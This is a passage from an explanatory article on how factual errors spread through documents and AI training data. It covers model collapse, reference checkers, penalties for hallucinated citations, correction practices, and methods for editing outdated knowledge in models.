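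In practice, models often favour their most probable answers, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, and this makes majority answers even more common. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each token with the probability it learned. At 0.5, the odds between two one-token answers are squared, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. If the next generation learns those odds and also writes at 0.5, they become 81 to 1, and the wrong interval makes up almost 99% of the answers. Where most copies are correct, as with well-documented facts, the same process would make errors rarer.

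Models are also trained on the output of other companies' models. Vu and colleagues studied this with linear regression and experiments on language models, and found that it can give a model knowledge missing from its own data but can also make different models perform more alike. Both correct and incorrect test intervals could spread this way.

### Measuring facts over generations

Few experiments track factual accuracy directly. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tracked it in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, using Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They trained each generation briefly on 8,000 short passages based on Wikipedia, of which the previous generation had written 25%, 50% or 100%. They then asked it 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography, history and world religions.

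One study of model collapse describes three stages. At first, the model keeps its knowledge. In the second stage, called knowledge collapse, it gives well-formed, confident answers that are increasingly wrong. Finally, it stops following instructions and produces nonsense. When all the training passages were synthetic, the model reached the final stage quickly. When 25% or 50% were synthetic, it spent much longer giving fluent wrong answers.

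One question asked what motivated the Spanish in the Americas, according to a passage about Hernando Cortés. With 25% synthetic data, the model still correctly chose "Expanding territories under Spanish control" in the fourth generation, but by the sixth it had switched to "Escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 0.94. With 50% synthetic data, it had switched by the fourth.

This is closer to the relief-valve problem than a list of jackrabbits, because a reader would see nothing odd about the wrong answer. But the experiment has several weaknesses:

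- The researchers report no version with 0% synthetic data. Repeated training on short Wikipedia passages might have weakened the model's answers even if people had written every passage.
- Generation 0 is supposed to be the same unmodified model in every version. For the Cortés question, however, it is right in the 25% and 50% versions and wrong in the 100% version.
- The wording of the questions mattered a great deal. On American history, with 50% synthetic data, average accuracy over ten generations was 72% when the model was asked for a short answer and 41% when the prompt included worked examples. If the model had simply lost the facts, the two figures should have been closer, so some of the decline was probably in its ability to handle the prompt.

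Keisha and colleagues also tried training on Wikipedia passages about religion. Accuracy on the religion questions fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general passages. Over 15 generations, that adds up to about 1 point instead of 13. However, they chose the passages by comparing them with the test questions, so the training text may have contained some of the answers. The approach might help a company training a model on one narrow subject, but they tested only one subject and one small model.

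Two other papers suggest that an overall score can hide a loss of knowledge. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that repeated training on synthetic instructions could strengthen what a model already did well while weakening skills it had barely learned. *ForTIFAI* (2025) found that, after five rounds of accumulating synthetic data, a modified training objective preserved factual knowledge better than the usual one. The choice of training method therefore still matters when synthetic data accumulates, at least for small models.

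These experiments measure whether models become less accurate on facts they previously got right. None of them introduces a specific false claim in the first generation and counts how often later generations repeat it, which would test more directly what happens to an error in a manual.

### Curated synthetic data and current models

Developers also generate synthetic data on purpose. Vu and colleagues note that Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic "textbook" data and later used synthetic data to fill gaps in the models' mathematical reasoning. Developers who generate their own data, rather than collecting whatever AI text is online, decide what to generate and can check it before training and throw some away.

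Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that checking synthetic examples can prevent collapse. Even an imperfect check can help a lot. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 95% of the accepted answers will be right, so the next model trains on better data than its predecessor produced.

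The gain depends on whether the checker can recognise the error. A program can run code or verify a calculation, but it can't work out a test interval without the right edition of the standard. If the checker is another model that learned the same wrong interval, it may accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. The accepted answers would then be no more accurate than the originals, although the checked dataset would look more trustworthy.

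Leading models show no public sign of collapse. Techopedia's *Model Collapse* quotes Saachin Bhatt, who founded an AI consultancy, as saying there is "no credible public evidence" that AI-written training data has degraded GPT, Gemini, Claude or Llama. One consultant's opinion is weak evidence, but published tests support it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations users flagged.

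Such progress does not show that synthetic data is harmless. New models also benefit from more computing power, better training methods and more careful data selection, any of which could outweigh a modest loss of accuracy from AI-written text. Separating these effects would require paired training runs, like those needed to trace a fabricated citation, and tests on both obscure and common facts.

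A later model can also be more accurate on average and still repeat a particular error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were far more capable than GPT-3, yet all three reproduced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

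## What removes an error once it has spread

Before the compressor manual was published, anyone with the right edition of the standard could have corrected the relief-valve interval in a minute. Once the contractor and the training firm have copied it, someone has to find and correct each copy, and correcting a model that has learned it requires a different remedy. Early remedies therefore usually take less work, but each one misses some kinds of error.

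### Checking references before publication

A reference checker looks up each entry in public catalogues and flags those it can't match. It needs to compare more than the title. Nature (2026) describes a citation whose title resembled that of a 2021 preprint by the researcher Cabanac, so a lenient title search might have matched the two. But the citation gave the wrong journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

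As in the citation audits, even a very good checker will raise mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of references that are fabricated, c the share of those that the checker catches, and w the share of real references it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

Suppose 1 reference in 500 is fabricated, and a checker catches 90% of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. Among 5,000 references, or about 100 papers, it will flag nine of the ten fabrications and about 50 real references, so only about 15% of its flags will be right. At two minutes per reference, a person could still check all 59 flagged references in about two hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole set.

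The free tools that Badalova and Mayr tested in 2026 fall well short of this. The test used 104 references from three documents, and 33 of the references had problems ranging from unverifiable works to mismatched authors.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Hours to check its flags on 5,000 references (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 85 |
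| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 80 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 66 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 124 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47 |

The last column assumes two minutes per flag and 1 fabrication in 500 references. At that rate, fewer than one in 200 flags from any of the five tools would be correct. HalRef flagged real references slightly more often than faulty ones, perhaps because it was designed for papers in one conference's layout. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from a single document, so the tools may do better on ordinary papers.

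Another approach is to stop the model from inventing references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains how academic search tools can do this. The system retrieves real papers and labels each one, and the model must cite those labels. An ordinary program then checks every label in the draft against the retrieved list and makes the model try again if one doesn't match. The program also adds the reference details, so the model never writes them.

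Tay ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty catalogue entries. The models that Xu and colleagues asked for reference lists did far worse, inventing 14% to 95% of their references. But a sample of 100 could contain no fabrications even if the true rate were as high as about 3%, so the test can't show that these tools beat the average published paper, where the rate is below 1% in most archives. The method also fails if the catalogue lists invented works.

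### Checking claims, commands and editions

A reference can be real and still not support the sentence that cites it. For example, Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells reference checks, cites GPT-6 Astra's 4.2% hallucination rate on a benchmark and concludes that a list of 30 references from the model could contain one invented entry. The post gives no evidence that the benchmark tested reference lists.

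False alarms are a smaller problem for programs that check whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, because unsupported citations are much more common. If 14.5% of citations misrepresent their source, as in the review of medical papers from before ChatGPT, and a checker catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the sound ones, about 94% of its flags would be correct. Even if it wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, about 60% of its flags would be correct.

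A checker that good is hard to build because it needs the full text of the source, which is often behind a paywall, and must detect when a sentence claims slightly more than the evidence supports. Detecting this was hard for current models in the test by Liu and colleagues. Tay mentions a recent tool, SemanticCite, which reads the full text and sorts citations into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain.

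Software documentation can be tested more directly. A program can extract every command from a README, run it on a clean machine with the stated library versions, and compare the result with the output described in the README. Rerunning the test after each change to the software also catches lines that have become outdated. The main work is maintaining the test machine and the expected outputs.

An automated test of a documented command must check the result as well as whether the command ran without an error. A command that tests nothing, or that installs a package a stranger has published under a name the AI invented, can still appear to succeed. This kind of test can't check statements in prose, such as a sentence about relief valves, because a program can't run them.

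A company can record where each such claim came from. An entry for the corrected line might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Test the relief valve every 12 months |
| Source | Title, edition and clause of the standard |
| Checked | Name of the person who opened the standard, and the date |
| Used in | Manual, maintenance schedule, training slide |

When a new edition of the standard comes out, the company can search the record for every claim that depends on the old one. The last field of each entry lists the other documents to correct. Checking the 600 claims in the sixty-page manual would take roughly 50 hours at five minutes each. Recording them at a minute each would add ten hours. A company could save time by recording only numbers, clause references and safety instructions.

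A detailed record doesn't prove that anyone opened the source. All six footnotes to the invented book in Deloitte's report had page numbers. To verify a record, a second person would have to look up a sample of its entries.

### Penalties for authors

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to revise its summary. After the ban, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them.

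arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can request reinstatement after the year. arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, and typically lifts the restriction after three such submissions. CERN Courier describes the policy as a matter of enforcing existing rules.

Several AI conferences reject papers for the same fault.

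| Venue | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | One-year suspension, then in some cases peer-reviewed work only |
| ICLR 2026 | Hallucinated references | Rejection |
| ACL 2026 | Any citation of a nonexistent work | Rejection, even after acceptance |
| EMNLP 2026 | One title that does not exist, or three references with at least half the authors wrong | Rejection, with no second attempt that year for the same paper |
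| EACL 2027 | Any unverifiable reference | Possible rejection, and a possible bar on all the authors for 2027 and 2028 |

ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats such references as a breach of its code of ethics. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, rejected more than 100 already accepted papers and later required them to go through the normal resubmission process. EMNLP, another language-processing conference, warned in its *Call for Main Conference Papers* that authors might be unable to submit papers in 2026 and 2027. According to Paperpal, EMNLP eventually rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors and proposed further limits for 2027 only for the 35 authors with more than one rejected paper.

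Another large conference, NeurIPS, had not decided what to do about at least 53 papers from 2025 when a Columbia University statistics blog discussed them in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). The options included retracting the papers and letting the authors correct them.

The published counts can't show whether penalties reduce errors. EMNLP's figure is larger than ACL's, but it covers submissions, while ACL's covers accepted papers. A fair test would repeat Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv before and after May 2026, and compare the change with that at an archive that introduced no such penalty.

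arXiv's penalty may be hard to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that arXiv would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and that authors have little reason to change if few are punished. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. If 1% contained an invented reference, its staff would have had more than 300 cases to judge that month.

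Critics also object that bans punish honest mistakes. *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) quotes Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, who compares a hallucinated reference to driving 3mph over the speed limit. Miller argues that errors enter as co-authors pass drafts back and forth. The 258 papers that EMNLP rejected averaged 4.5 authors, and most of them may never have worked on the faulty reference.

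David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, replies that references are easy to check, and argues that authors who don't bother can't be trusted to have checked their data carefully. His suspicion is reasonable for a paper with many invented references, but most affected papers have only one or two, and an author can copy a wrong entry from a website's "cite" button without using AI. EMNLP's rule allows up to two references with badly wrong authors but none with a nonexistent title, so a strict reading could catch authors who trusted that button.

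Miller also says that hallucinated references are too obviously wrong to damage the literature, and that misrepresenting a real source is much worse. The first claim fits the evidence less well than the second, because Google Scholar lists some invented works and later authors have cited them.

ACL and its European counterpart, EACL, both have people confirm a program's flags before rejecting a paper. This check is essential because 85% of the flags in the worked example were wrong. It protects authors whose references are real, but it can't show whether a bad reference came from carelessness or a copying mistake. A graduated penalty would suit that uncertainty better, with a correction for one bad reference and a ban for many or for repeat offences.

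### Corrections that name what changed

After publication, someone has to notice the error and persuade the publisher to act. This seldom happens, judging by the Lancet audit, in which more than 98% of the affected papers had no correction or other response.

A correction can also repeat the error. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes an article whose first replacement reference list contained more nonexistent sources, and only the second replacement list was real. Even a real source may not support the sentence that cites it, so the author should check the sentence again after replacing a reference.

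Retraction is for documents that readers can no longer rely on. Tay reports that Springer Nature retracted its machine-learning textbook after failing to verify 25 of the 46 references, and that the publisher stated in the notice that it no longer had confidence in the book. In May 2026, the British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers over suspected AI-generated references, Grove reports. Tay notes that a retraction can come too late for anyone who has already relied on the paper's claims, especially in a review article that others then cite. Whoever wrote the review would have to recheck the status of every source long after finishing it.

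Penalties for retractions may make them rarer. India's leading research funder will soon require applicants to declare their retractions. Sholto David, who investigates faulty research, told Grove that such measures could discourage universities from retracting their own bad papers. A funder could reduce this risk by treating retractions that authors request themselves differently from those that follow a complaint.

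Readers can learn little from a correction. The EU agency ENISA published two reports with faulty footnotes, one of which was *Threat Landscape 2025*. The revised version, by Boutemeur and colleagues, has a log on its last page with two entries, each with only a date and the words "References edited". *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from the Stanford security research centre CISAC, notes that the revision corrected some links.

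If a company had copied three statements from the October edition into its security training, it couldn't tell from the log whether the footnotes for those statements were among the faulty ones, whether ENISA replaced a broken link or the whole source, or whether anyone reconsidered the statements. To find out, the company would need a copy of the old edition to compare with the new one. The revised executive summary still says that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering, and the log doesn't show whether ENISA changed the source for that claim.

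A useful correction entry would give the page, the old text, the new text, the reason for the change, and whether the conclusion still holds. For the compressor manual, it could read: "Page 31: The relief-valve test interval is 12 months. Earlier versions wrongly gave 36 months. Reschedule any test that was scheduled using those versions." A contractor could then search for "36 months" and find the copied line. 3GPP's Change Requests already record much of this information, so the practice is feasible for large technical documents.

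### Why deleting the original is not enough

Each copy of a document is a separate file, so changing or deleting the original doesn't change the copies. In the simple model of spread, an error with a reproduction number of 0.72 reaches about 3.6 documents, including the first. If the company deletes the first one after others have copied it, the other 2.6 documents, or 72% of the total, still appear. The surviving share in this model always equals the reproduction number. Deleting the first AI-written file that named `react-codeshift` would have left the command in more than 200 other projects.

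Deletion also removes the best place for a correction. A reader who follows an old link to the manual finds an error message, and a search engine finds only the copies. If the company keeps the page and lists both the correct interval and the wrong one, people and AI systems that search for the wrong interval can find the correction. Chatbots appear to have stopped treating bixonimania as real because they could find online articles about the hoax.

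The company should then contact the people who copied the sentence, starting with those whose documents others are most likely to copy. One message to the training firm may prevent more copies than messages to ten workshops that never publish. Without a record of who used the manual, the company has to search for the sentence and will miss copies that people have reworded or translated.

### Correcting models

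Correcting the documents and updating the index can fix errors in an assistant that searches for documents. A company with its own collection can remove the old manual within a day and filter searches by edition. Filtering by edition accounted for most of VersionRAG's improvement. These fixes take little effort, but they work only when the assistant searches and uses what it finds.

Developers can also edit what a model has stored without retraining it. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten editing methods on outdated Python library functions, such as `torch.svd()`, which PyTorch is replacing with `torch.linalg.svd()`. They tested each of three small coding models on about 900 to 1,400 code-completion prompts that had made it choose the outdated function before editing.

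They checked whether the edited model used the new function for the same prompt and for a different prompt that called for the same correction. They also checked whether it still gave its earlier answers to unrelated prompts. AdaLoRA, the editing method that was best at making the corrections, adjusts small sets of added numbers throughout the model. The team's own version, AdaLoRA-L, first identifies the layers that matter for all functions and leaves them unchanged. ReplaceAPI scans each answer for outdated names, substitutes the new name from a list and lets the model continue from there, without changing the model itself.

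| Method | New function, same prompt | New function, different prompt | Unrelated answers that matched the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.0–3.3% | 0.8–2.6% | 86.4–99.5% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1–99.0% | 58.0–74.2% | 49.2–55.0% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2–99.2% | 74.3–84.3% | 80.0–88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8–98.2% | 96.6–97.6% | 86.3–99.2% |

AdaLoRA almost always made the correction but changed about half of the unrelated answers. AdaLoRA-L changed considerably fewer of them and took an average of 3.8 seconds per edit. The unrelated prompts were a hard test because Lin and colleagues chose the ones most similar to the prompt used for each edit, and a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. Still, a developer who corrects one interval would have to test the model on many others afterwards.

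Some edits corrected the model's answer to a prompt without correcting the underlying knowledge. With GRACE, a method that stores corrections in an added memory, one model produced the new function for 97.8% of the original prompts but only 2.8% of the different ones. A developer who tested only the question in a user's complaint would think the error was gone.

ReplaceAPI did better on different prompts and hardly affected unrelated answers, but it often got the rest of the line wrong because a new function may need different inputs. On the original prompts, it got the whole line exactly right 13% to 23% of the time, compared with 64% to 92% for AdaLoRA-L. It also slows the system down, because it can't check an answer until the answer is complete. A list of corrections might work better for a test interval, where only one number needs to change, provided the program could recognise the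 claim in any wording.

These results come from models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and from code instead of prose. Four methods designed for facts such as who holds an office made under 10% of the corrections. They might do better on the relief-valve interval, which is closer to that kind of fact.

Retraining could remove the error more thoroughly, but Lin and colleagues consider it too expensive for frequent changes. Its success also depends on the text that the developer collects. If the contractor's manual and the training slide are still online with the wrong interval, the new model may learn the error from them, even if the original manual has been correct for years.
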